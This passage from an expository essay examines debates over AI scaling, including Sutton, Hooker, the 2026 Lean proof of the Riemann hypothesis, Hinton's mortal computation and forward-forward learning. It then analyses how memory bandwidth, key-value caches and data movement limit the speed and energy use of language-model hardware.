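Sutton's doubts are more surprising, because language models look like the greatest success of *The Bitter Lesson*. In another interview with Patel, in September 2025, he pointed out that they use enormous amounts of computing but learn from what people have written, so they are partly another way to build in human knowledge. In pre-training, a model learns what a person would say next, but gets no feedback on whether acting on those words would have worked. Sutton expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language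 models. His view of computing power hasn't changed, but he thinks developers are using it for the wrong kind of learning.

### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, from the lab that Hooker then led, also beats BLOOM 176B, despite having only 4.5% as many weights. She also plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Over that period, more and more of the large models scored below the best model with under 13 billion weights.

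She repeats these examples in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* and argues that many recent gains came from techniques that add little training compute, such as training models to follow instructions and letting them reason step by step. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she also objects that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, while results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

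A small model has few weights, but it hasn't necessarily used little compute, because its developers may have trained it on much more text. At six FLOP per weight per token, the developers' published figures give approximately these totals:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
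| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |

Llama-3 8B used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, so outperforming BLOOM would not be evidence against the importance of computing power. Falcon is a better example for Hooker's argument, because it had over 22 times as many weights as Llama-3 8B and used about five times the compute, yet performed worse. The real saving in compute was probably more than fivefold, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per weight, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, which was designed to make the best use of its training compute. Meta could have trained a better model with the same compute by making it larger, but a small model takes less compute to run.

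Some of this saving depends on earlier large models. Hooker includes distillation among the causes of progress. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one, whose compute isn't counted in the small model's total. Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to help choose the training text for Llama 3. Developers who enter a public ranking know which tests it uses, so part of the improvement may come from preparing for those tests.

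Hooker compares new small models with old large ones. Among models that the same company built at the same time with the same methods, the larger usually performs better, as Llama-3 70B does compared with Llama-3 8B. Her comparison shows that better data and methods raise the return on each unit of compute, and some methods raise it more at larger scales. These are improvements to existing methods, whereas McCarthy and Byrnes argue that human-level AI requires a method nobody has found yet.

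### The test of 2026

Yudkowsky wrote his 2021 essay partly against the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much compute human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. He expected a new approach to make such calculations useless. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that no such approach had appeared and that the scaling laws had mostly held. The largest surprise since the forecast was the discovery, around 2024, that models do much better when they can work longer on each question. Cotra's main error was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency had actually tripled each year, roughly. Ideas had mattered more than she thought, but they were successive improvements to one approach. Yudkowsky had also argued that human-level AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's estimate of the 2050s,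 whether through current methods or new ones, and that part of his argument has held up well.

In mid-2025 a mathematically trained commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that OpenAI's o3 model produced a faulty proof at least 95% of the time when asked to prove anything difficult. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's language model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Byrnes had used this problem to show that a simple idea can resist decades of effort. Alpöge guided the approach, but he found the proof with a kind of system that Byrnes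 had classed with search engines and programming tools.

The proof refutes the claim that language models can't get much beyond what people already know. Byrnes argued that their power comes "almost entirely from imitation learning on human text", which has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. But Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. Another commenter had already suggested that models might pass the ceiling if developers rewarded them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, since nobody would need to know the solution in advance. This training is also a step toward the learning from results that Sutton wanted, although developers added it to language models instead of replacing them.

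Progress on long tasks supports the same conclusion. In February, the longest tasks that models could usually complete were close to a full day of skilled human work. By December, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take an expert a day or more. Language models can therefore do more than short exercises. Neither result meets the harder test that Byrnes set, which is to build a company from scratch to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help.

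McCarthy could still say that all this computation is a sign of ignorance, and he might be right. Researchers understand very little of how a large model arrives at a proof. But they have the proof anyway, so in this case their lack of understanding did not hold them back as he expected. Sutskever's doubts about scale are harder to check, because developers added computing power and improved their methods in the same months.

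The claim about data efficiency still holds. Somebody who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of twenty. Llama-3 8B, a small model by today's standards, trained on about 50,000 times as much text, assuming a token is three quarters of a word. A new proof doesn't reduce that ratio. It also provides little evidence about LeCun's world models, since mathematics is the subject in which a machine can most easily check its work without interacting with the physical world.

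People and language models also still differ in how they learn on the job. Patel remarked that a new employee is probably worth the cost after six months, and Sutskever thinks people manage this because they keep learning, even though a language model contains far more knowledge. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. The model can keep notes and reread them later, which helps, but people don't learn a job only by rereading notes.

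How much these gaps matter depends on how hard they are to work around. Byrnes, replying to his critics, gave the example of an AI running a restaurant. Developers of language models would collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practice in, though human owners need neither. If AI systems become able to do that preparation cheaply for each new job, companies can make up for slow learning by buying more chips. For jobs where nobody can collect the data or build a good simulation, more chips won't help much, and somebody will have to find a way for machines to learn from a few weeks on the job.

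## The view that hardware and software should not be separated

John Backus, who led the creation of FORTRAN, used his 1977 Turing Award lecture to attack the style of programming that FORTRAN had made popular. Wordyard's *backus liberated* (2007) quotes the passage that named the von Neumann bottleneck. Backus disliked the delay caused by the connection to memory, but he thought it more important that the connection was also an "intellectual bottleneck". It carried one word (the small, fixed amount of data that a machine handles as a unit) at a time, and programmers had got used to thinking in the same way when they should have been thinking about the whole task.

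Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, gives the example of a bill, where the seller multiplies each price by the quantity ordered and adds up the results. A unit in a neural network does the same with its inputs and weights. Suppose the prices are 1, 2 and 3 and the quantities are 4, 5 and 6. A conventional program starts a total at zero and goes through the items in turn, so the total becomes 4, then 14, then 32. Backus would use three operations on whole lists: pair the prices with the quantities, multiply every pair, and add up the products. His version doesn't specify the order of the multiplications, so a machine with three multipliers can do them all at once.

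He also wanted computers that suited such programs. Gyula Mago of the University of North Carolina had designed one as a tree of up to a million small cells. The cells at the bottom store data and calculate with it, and the cells above combine their results. Adding a thousand numbers one after another takes 999 steps, but a tree takes ten, because each level adds all its pairs at once.

John McCarthy disagreed in *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), a file that carries his initials. He argued that parallelism is what relieves the bottleneck, and that programmers can have it in either style. He was largely right. Today's AI chips do thousands of multiplications at once, and engineers mostly program them in fairly conventional languages. But Backus was also partly right, because those programs usually instruct the chip to multiply two whole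 tables of numbers rather than going through the entries one by one.

Backus wanted to bring memory and processor together, but his programs would still have run on any machine that supported the language. Geoffrey Hinton later proposed giving up this independence of programs from particular hardware too, for reasons that come from analog electronics.

### Circuits that compute as neurons do

Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, pioneered neuromorphic circuits, which imitate how nervous systems process signals. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, explains why conventional chips use so much energy. Charging a wire that crosses a chip takes far more energy than switching the transistor at the end of it, and Mead estimates that digital designs lose a factor of more than 1,000 in energy efficiency this way. Sending a signal off the chip takes at least another thousand times as much energy.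 Digital designs also use many transistors for each operation, and a processor core may devote about a million to floating-point arithmetic.

In Mead's alternative, a single transistor does the multiplication. The circuit is analog, so it represents numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages instead of patterns of ones and zeros. Each weight is stored as an electric charge on one transistor. The input arrives as a voltage, and the current through the transistor is roughly the input multiplied by the weight. All the transistors that feed one unit share a wire, where their currents add up without any further circuitry. With inputs of 4 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and 2, each transistor passes 2 units of current, and the wire carries 4. Each weight stays in the transistor that multiplies by it, so it doesn't have to be moved.

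Mead sketches a chip for a network with 400 layers of 50,000 units, or about a trillion weights. If each weight occupies a square 30 nanometers on a side, a layer fits in a square 1.5 millimeters on a side, and the whole network fits on a chip 30 millimeters across. He thinks it might run on a ten-thousandth of the power a digital chip would need. Nobody has built such a chip, but in 2011 engineers made a programmable analog array that used a thousandth of the energy of the best digital designs of the time.

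Mead acknowledges the risks of analog circuits. Small errors accumulate from layer to layer, whereas digital circuits restore the signal at every step by treating anything close to a 1 as a 1. No two transistors are exactly alike, and the differences matter more as transistors shrink. To load a trained network into an analog chip, engineers would have to set, measure, correct and remeasure each weight, then do the same for every other chip. Even at a million weights a second, a trillion weights would take more than eleven days.

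### Mortal computation

Hinton drew the more radical conclusion that if no two devices are alike, engineers could stop trying to load the same network into all of them and let each device learn for itself. He called this mortal computation in his 2022 paper "The Forward-Forward Algorithm". As Kleiner quotes him, the learned values are useful only on one piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

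In a Cambridge talk summarized in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton explained that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that different machines can carry out exactly the same computation. People needed this exactness when they had to tell a computer every step. A computer that learns might not need it, and could use cheap, low-power analog parts, along with their individual peculiarities.

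For example, suppose a transistor passes 10% more current than it should on one chip, and 10% less on another. Training would give the first chip a lower weight and the second a higher one, so both would produce the right answer. But copying the first chip's weight to the second would make the second chip's answer about 18% too low.

The next difficulty is the training method. Developers train nearly all neural networks by backpropagation. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the error. To do this, it needs to know how every part of the network responds to its input. Designers specify these responses exactly for a digital chip, but nobody knows them all for an analog one. A trainer could change one weight at a time and watch the output, but a network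 with a billion weights would need a billion trial runs to correct the weights once. Hinton wanted a method that works without a good model of the device.

As another possible solution, Mead suggests sending error signals backward through the same transistors that carried the original signals forward, so that the chip's peculiarities would affect both in a similar way. He calls the idea speculative and expects it to require "some major inventions".

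Finally, the knowledge has to be transferred to a new device before the old one fails. Hinton proposes distillation, in which the new device learns from the old one's outputs. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes this kind of education as "a slow and painful process".

This view doesn't require machines that can compute things a digital computer can't. On the more modest of Kleiner's two readings, a mortal computation is an ordinary one that no outside programmer knows in full. The argument for mortal computation is about efficiency. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) argues that large efficiency gains come only from using a device's own physics to do the calculation, but that this ties each network to its device.

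### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's paper also proposed a way for such devices to learn. In the forward-forward algorithm each layer has its own test to pass, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. It works like this:

1. The trainer prepares correct and incorrect examples. A picture of a seven with the label "7" is correct, and the same picture with the label "3" is incorrect.
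2. The example goes into the first layer, and the training program adds up the squares of that layer's outputs. The total is the layer's goodness.
3. The program adjusts the layer's weights to increase goodness for correct examples and reduce it for incorrect ones.
4. The layer passes on its outputs, scaled to a standard size so that the next layer can't simply reuse the goodness score. The next layer then repeats the process.

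Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, give the formula for the probability that a layer assigns to an example being correct:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − G))

G is the goodness and θ is a threshold. If a correct example produces outputs of 2 and 1 in a layer, the goodness is 5, and with a threshold of 4 the probability is 73%. If an incorrect example produces outputs of 1.5 and 1, the goodness is 3.25 and the probability is 32%. Training pushes the probability toward 100% for correct examples and toward zero for incorrect ones. To identify a new digit, the program can try all ten labels and choose the one with the highest total goodness.

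On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that the method was about as accurate as backpropagation but took 4 to 13 times as long to train and used 3 to 10 times as much energy. Since those tests ran on digital hardware, they are poor evidence about the analog devices Hinton had in mind. The drop in accuracy on harder pictures is more worrying. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) reports that Hinton's version identified about 59% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs of ten kinds of object. That is some 35 percentage points below convolutional networks trained with backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object, it identified only about 6%, according to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025).

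Researchers have improved the method a great deal since then. Chen reached 91.8% on CIFAR-10. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, were the first to train it on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand kinds of object, and reached 51.6%. On a version of ImageNet with a hundred kinds, Chen reached only 49.4% and took this as a sign that the method was near its limit. But Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, reached 73% on the same task by including in the goodness score how a layer's outputs vary together, so at least part of that limit came from Chen's design. Their best result was 84%, within 3.6 points of backpropagation, but to get it they let error signals travel backward within blocks of layers, which Hinton wanted to avoid.

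Language has been much harder. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes with both methods and measured their perplexity, for which lower scores are better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token.

| Weights | Backpropagation | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 275 |
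| 51 million | 39 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 258 |

The largest forward-forward model did no better than the one less than half its size, while models trained with backpropagation kept improving as they grew. Wu and colleagues think one reason is that all the layers change at once, so each layer learns from inputs that keep shifting. They also argue that deeper layers come to respond to different inputs in nearly the same way because no layer receives a signal about the final task. In another experiment, they divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let error signals flow within each block. Accuracy was 53% when every layer learned alone and 79% when all twelve formed a single block, compared with 86% for ordinary backpropagation. Most of the gap therefore came from training the layers separately. Brains probably don't use backpropagation in its usual form, so a better local method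 may well exist, but current forms of forward-forward are far from able to train a useful language model.

### The advantage of identical copies

Even with a good learning method, mortal devices would have a serious disadvantage, because a trained model could not simply be copied from one device to another. A commenter on *Hinton* (2023), a LessWrong post by the gears to ascension, asked in effect whether being able to copy a trained model would outweigh any savings. Hinton came to a similar view that year. The web page *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying that trying to design analog language models at Google made him "fully realize the advantage of being digital".

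Digital copies of a model can train on different text and share what they learn. Suppose two copies have a weight of 0.50. One trains on chemistry, which would raise the weight by 0.04, and the other on law, which would lower it by 0.02. Both copies then apply the average change and set the weight to 0.51. When thousands of copies do this for every weight, each one also learns from the text the others processed. Mortal devices can't do this, because a weight of 0.51 has a different effect on each device.

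Distillation shares knowledge much more slowly than exchanging weights does, a difference that impressed Hinton. A sentence of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most about 330 bits. One exchange of weights between copies of an 8-billion-weight model, at 16 bits each, carries 128 billion bits. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since much of what the copies exchange is redundant, and a teacher model can also pass on the probability of every token it didn't choose.

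Being able to copy a trained model can also save energy in training. Suppose mortal devices use a thousandth as much energy as digital ones, and a company wants 10,000 of them. If each has to learn from scratch, training them all takes ten times as much energy as training one digital model and copying it. The company could still save energy overall if its customers used the devices heavily enough.

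Training time is a harder problem. Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so one device performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 23 years. Digital developers spread the work over thousands of chips that pool their weight changes. A mortal device of that speed would need a way to learn from far less data, as people do, which seems to be the same discovery that McCarthy's successors are waiting for.

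Engineers may be able to keep much of the energy saving without losing the ability to copy trained models. In a reply to the commenter, the gears to ascension argued that the savings Hinton wanted require only that chips calculate inside their memory, not that every chip be unique. Such chips would end the separation of memory from processor that Backus and Mead complained about, and a company could still train a model once and copy it.

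### The hardware lottery

Digital methods may look better only because researchers have digital machines to try them on. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this kind of argument its name. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the delay in adopting deep neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the algorithms, including backpropagation and convolution, but deep networks weren't widely accepted until the 2010s. Ordinary processors (CPUs) were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, because they did few calculations at once and soon ran out of memory bandwidth. GPUs do many simple calculations at the same time. They were developed for graphics and video games, but in the 2000s researchers discovered that they also suited neural networks.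 In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Earlier neural networks lacked more than hardware. AlexNet also relied on 1.2 million labeled pictures and on dropout, a new technique that stops a network from memorizing its training examples. Suitable hardware doesn't guarantee success either. Hooker notes that engineers designed most of the special AI machines of the 1980s for logic programming, yet logic-based AI lost to neural networks despite having these machines and its own languages.

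Capsule networks may have been held back by the available hardware. They group units into capsules that represent parts of an object and how the parts fit together, so that the network can recognize the object from a new angle. Where the capsules in one layer send their results must be coordinated, a process that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, which are optimized for multiplying tables of numbers. Hinton proposed the idea. According to Mead, he found existing methods of image recognition intellectually unsatisfying and asked his student Alex Krizhevsky to work on capsules. Krizhevsky preferred to work on getting better performance from his GPUs, which led to AlexNet. Nobody knows whether capsules would have prevailed on hardware that suited them, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer.

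People have asked the same question about transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that companies could commit to transformers because their chips suit that design, and neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. But text diffusion is an odd example of a design that chips could hold back, since it works on many tokens at once, which GPUs do well. Recurrent networks, which transformers replaced, are a better example. They process a text one token after another, which leaves much of a GPU idle during training, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text together. The transformer's inventors wanted this, so its fit with the hardware was hardly luck. Transformers also had an advantage unrelated to speed. When Kaplan and colleagues compared the two designs at equal numbers of weights, transformers were better at predicting tokens late in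 a long text, because they made more use of what came much earlier.

Hardware strongly affects how fast a method runs, but it has much less effect on what the method learns from a given amount of data. Hardware can therefore explain some of the trouble with capsule networks, but little of forward-forward's poor performance. Wu and colleagues used forward-forward and backpropagation to train networks of the same sizes on the same amounts of text, and a faster chip would not have improved forward-forward's perplexity of 258. However, backpropagation has had decades of refinement, which may explain some of the difference.

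By Hooker's figures, developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available, partly to create a market for it. They can simulate an unusual device on today's chips, though slowly and at small scale. For mortal computation, developing the algorithms first is probably the only practical order, because a company that bought the devices first would have no good way to train them and could not load a finished model into them.

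## How moving data limits neural networks on today's machines

People who blame the von Neumann bottleneck for slow or expensive AI may mean any of three limits. The first is the one Backus complained about, a channel that carries one word at a time. The second is the memory wall, the widening gap between how fast processors calculate and how fast memory supplies them with data, which computer designers began to worry about in the 1990s. The third, a concern for chip designers, is distance, because moving a number along a wire takes energy however fast the wire is. GPUs have largely escaped the first limit, but the other two affect them badly.

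### From Backus's channel to the memory wall

Engineers eased Backus's problem in ordinary processors long ago. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Kruger (2008) calls it "the original wall" and credits the improvement to caches (small, fast memories beside the processor) and branch prediction (guessing which instructions the processor will need next).

A recent GPU has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips piled on top of each other right beside the processor. Each stack of the 2023 generation has 1,024 pins, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), so about 8,000 bits can arrive at once. Google's AI chips (TPUs) have a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, and each number passes from one multiplier to the next. This lets the chip use the data it fetches more than 100 times, according to *Architectures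 for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025).

MLSysBook's *AI Acceleration* describes such chips as a shift away from the von Neumann architecture. That is fair in that they don't move data one word at a time, but they still store the weights apart from the multipliers and have to move data between the two.

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, gave the memory wall its name. They started from the average time a processor takes to get a piece of data:

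t = p × c + (1 − p) × m

Here p is the probability that the data is already in the cache, c is the time to fetch it from there, and m is the time to fetch it from main memory. They assumed a cache that takes one processor cycle and has the data 99% of the time, and a main memory that takes four cycles. The average access time is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 cycles, so memory hardly slows the processor. But processors were getting 80% faster each year and memory only 7%. At those rates m, counted in processor cycles, grows by 68% a year, and the average access time reaches 8.25 cycles in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average passes five cycles, a faster processor no longer helps.

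Wulf and McKee called their own forecast "probably wrong too", because every earlier prediction that computers would stop improving had failed. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* argues that their main mistake was to assume a fixed rate of cache misses. Many programs reuse the same data, so a bigger cache lets them fetch from main memory less often. Processors also stopped getting 80% faster every year.

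A large language model is much closer to the case that Wulf and McKee feared. It uses nearly every weight once for each token it writes. NVIDIA's A100 GPU has a 40-megabyte cache, which would hold less than a tenth of one percent of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. By the time the chip reads the last weight, newer data has replaced the first ones in the cache, so the chip has to fetch them again for the next token. Because it always reads the weights in the same order, it can request each one well before using it. This hides the delay on any single request, which is what Wulf and McKee calculated, but it doesn't increase bandwidth, the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second.

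### The roofline rule

Engineers use the roofline rule to work out whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits a program. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give it as:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed in FLOP per second, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the program performs for each byte it fetches. On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line with I and then stays flat at P, like the outline of a roof. The line flattens at I = P / B. Programs with lower intensity are limited by bandwidth, and those with higher intensity are limited by arithmetic speed.

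For example, a chip roughly equal to a top GPU of 2025 can perform 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and read 8 terabytes per second, so its corner is at 500 operations per byte. In this example, the chip runs a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 70 billion weights of one byte each.

- To write one token, the chip reads 70 gigabytes, which takes 70 / 8,000 of a second, or 8.75 milliseconds.
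- It performs two operations per weight, or 140 billion, which takes 0.035 milliseconds.

The intensity is only 2 FLOP per byte, so the attainable speed is 16 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 0.4% of the peak. The model generates 114 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Making these units ten times faster would not increase the number of tokens generated per second.

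This phase, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time, is called decode. The usual way to make better use of the chip during decode is batching. The chip serves many requests together, and each time it reads a weight it uses it for all of them. The arithmetic takes longer with every extra request, but the reading doesn't:

| Requests sharing each read | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
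|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 0.035 | 114 | 114 |
| 50 | 8.75 | 1.75 | 114 | 5,700 |
| 250 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 114 | 28,600 |
| 500 | 8.75 | 17.5 | 57 | 28,600 |

Up to 250 requests, each additional user is almost free. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit and users slow each other down.

Real systems fall short of the upper bound this rule gives. Long, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Upright DRAM on Logic*, compared their model of inference with runs of an 8-billion-weight model on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, one request at a time. At one byte per weight, reading the weights at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second should take 2.4 milliseconds, but ten of the eleven runs took between 4.4 and 6.5 milliseconds per token. To match the measurements, Long and colleagues had to add about 2 milliseconds per token for the CPU that sends work to the GPU. So for small models, a substantial part of the delay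 does not come from the GPU's memory.

### The key-value cache

The table leaves out something that each user needs separately. As a transformer reads a text, it calculates two sets of numbers for every token in every layer, the keys and the values. When it writes a new token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and combines the values according to how well they match. The chip stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for the whole text each time. This store is the key-value cache, and its size is:

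2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama-3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, which makes 163,840 numbers per token across the model. At one byte per number, a conversation of 4,096 tokens takes 0.67 gigabytes of memory, and one of 131,072 tokens takes 21.5 gigabytes.

Batching works for weights because every user needs the same ones. But users have had different conversations, so the chip must read a different cache for each. Long and colleagues write that a batch of N requests allows up to 2N operations per byte of weights, but only a fixed number per byte of cache. For Llama-3 70B that number is 16, because eight parts of the network share each key and value and each perform two operations with it. This is far below the 500 that the chip needs. The main exception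 is text that several requests share, such as a company's standing instructions to the model, because the chip can keep one copy of its keys and values for all of them.

So the figure of 250 users is too optimistic. If each user has a 4,096-token conversation, their caches add 168 gigabytes to the 70 gigabytes of weights. Reading everything takes nearly 30 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 9. Adding users widens the gap, because each one adds 0.084 milliseconds of reading and 0.038 of arithmetic. For this model and chip, arithmetic never becomes the limit once conversations are longer than about 1,800 tokens (a few pages of text), however many users share the weights.

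Model designers have changed their networks because of this. In GPT-3, every attention head had its own keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that a text of 128,000 tokens, which is longer than GPT-3 could handle, would need a cache of 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the weights. Later designers let several heads share one set of keys and values, as in Llama-3, or stored a compressed version, as DeepSeek does. Compression cuts the cache to about a tenth of its size without much loss of quality. Patel and Singh interpret these changes as a response to hardware.

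Another popular design, the mixture-of-experts model, has made batching harder. Each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of them and sends each token to eight. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but it also splits the batch among the experts. With 250 requests, the average expert receives about eight tokens, so the chip uses that expert's weights only about eight times each time it reads them from memory. To give every expert 250 tokens, a company would have to serve 8,000 requests at once.

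### Reading prompts and training

Before a model can answer, it has to process the user's prompt, a phase called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for every token. On the assumed chip, the arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes 70 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes only 8.75 milliseconds. Arithmetic is therefore the limit, and a chip with more arithmetic capacity would be faster.

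Training is like prefill in this respect, because the text already exists and the chip can process thousands of tokens together. The difficulty is that no single chip is big enough or fast enough. When many chips train copies of one network, they have to average their proposed weight changes before they can continue. Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, gives a standard formula for how long this takes:

T = 2 × (N − 1) / N × M / b + 2 × (N − 1) × a

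N is the number of chips, M is the number of bytes each chip has to share, b is the speed of the links between them, and a is the delay on each message. For 1,000 chips, 140 gigabytes of weight changes (two bytes per weight) and links that carry 50 gigabytes per second, the first term is 5.6 seconds. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the chip needs 0.105 milliseconds of arithmetic per token. To spend as long calculating as exchanging data, each chip would have to process 53,000 tokens between exchanges. That is 53 million tokens across all the chips, more than developers normally want to use for one update of the weights.

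Developers get around this by dividing the network among groups of chips with faster links, so each chip holds and shares only part of the weights. But the chips in a group must then combine their partial results several times in every layer. Training is therefore also limited by data movement, though mostly between chips, and how much depends a great deal on how well engineers arrange the work.

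The networks between chips that suit training aren't ideal for decode. Ma and Patterson explain that training sends large messages, so it needs high bandwidth, while decode sends many small messages, so latency matters more.

Some training now includes a lot of decode, because when developers reward a model for solving problems with checkable answers, the model first has to write out its attempts one token at a time.

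### What it costs in energy

Engineers can hide the time spent reading data by doing arithmetic at the same time, but the reading still uses energy. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured runs on the A100, a 2020 chip with 7-nanometer transistors. Among runs that took the same time to within 10%, some used 6.6 times as much energy as others. Their model uses these figures for the A100 (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule).

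| Action on an A100 | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in a matrix unit | 0.70 |
| Moving a byte from memory next to the arithmetic units | 12.7 |
| Moving a byte from the chip's shared cache | 37.7 |
| Sending a byte over a link to another GPU | 64 |
| Moving a byte from HBM | 104.9 |

Reading a byte from HBM takes as much energy as 150 operations. For the newer H100, the ratio is 180, based on the figures used in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026): 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit, or about 93 per byte. Only part of this energy is used in the memory chips. By Karfakis and colleagues' figures, reading a bit from the A100's HBM takes 13.1 picojoules, about 8.5 of which go to moving it around on the GPU itself.

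Many articles use older numbers that show a larger gap. Patel and Singh write that reading 64 bits from memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few for an operation, a gap of "roughly three orders of magnitude". Those figures come from the engineer Mark Horowitz and apply to chips with 45-nanometer transistors, which were new in about 2008. The energy used by memory has since fallen more than the energy used by arithmetic. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021), a set of notes on a Google paper, lists the energy savings between 45 and 7 nanometers as 6.3-fold for main memory, thanks to HBM, 2.1- to 3.2-fold for multipliers, and less than twofold for wires. The older comparison also somewhat overstates the gap because 64 bits can hold eight one-byte weights.

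*Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning* (Vahdatpour and Zhang, 2026) repeats another popular figure from earlier work, that reading from main memory takes about 200 times as much energy as a multiplication and an addition. On an A100, reading a two-byte weight takes 210 picojoules and using it for one multiplication and addition takes 1.4, a ratio of 150, so this figure is less outdated than the previous one.

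Memory's share of a system's energy depends on how many times the chip uses each weight it reads, so a ratio of 150 does not mean that 99% of the energy goes to memory. With the A100's energy figures, reading the 70 gigabytes of weights in the example takes 7.3 joules, and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.1 joules. Reading accounts for 99% of the combined energy if the chip serves one user, 90% with 8 users, half with 75, and 23% with 250. Reading a 4,096-token cache for each of the 250 users as well raises the share to about half. These calculations ignore the smaller memories on the chip and its idle power.

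I can't find a single measurement of a whole AI system behind the common claim that 90% of the energy in computing goes to moving data. Similar claims have narrower origins.

In panel slides published by Stanford (2026), AMD's Ralph Wittig says that moving data accounts for up to 90% of the power used by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not counting the processor's power. Jouppi, citing Horowitz, says that in ordinary processors, control circuits and small on-chip memories use most of the energy of a matrix multiplication. At 45 nanometers, an 8-bit addition took only 0.03 picojoules, so nearly any other step would use more energy.

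Figures for complete systems are lower. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) measured NVIDIA's GB10, a small chip that combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. The GPU used 59% of the energy, the ordinary processor 10%, and everything else in the package, including the memory, 31%. In Long and colleagues' simulations, memory draws at most 6% of the power during prefill and 33% during decode. Neither result counts the energy of moving data within the processor, so the full share is higher. For language models, the strongest claim the evidence supports is roughly that moving data uses a large part of the energy, and most of it when few users share a chip.

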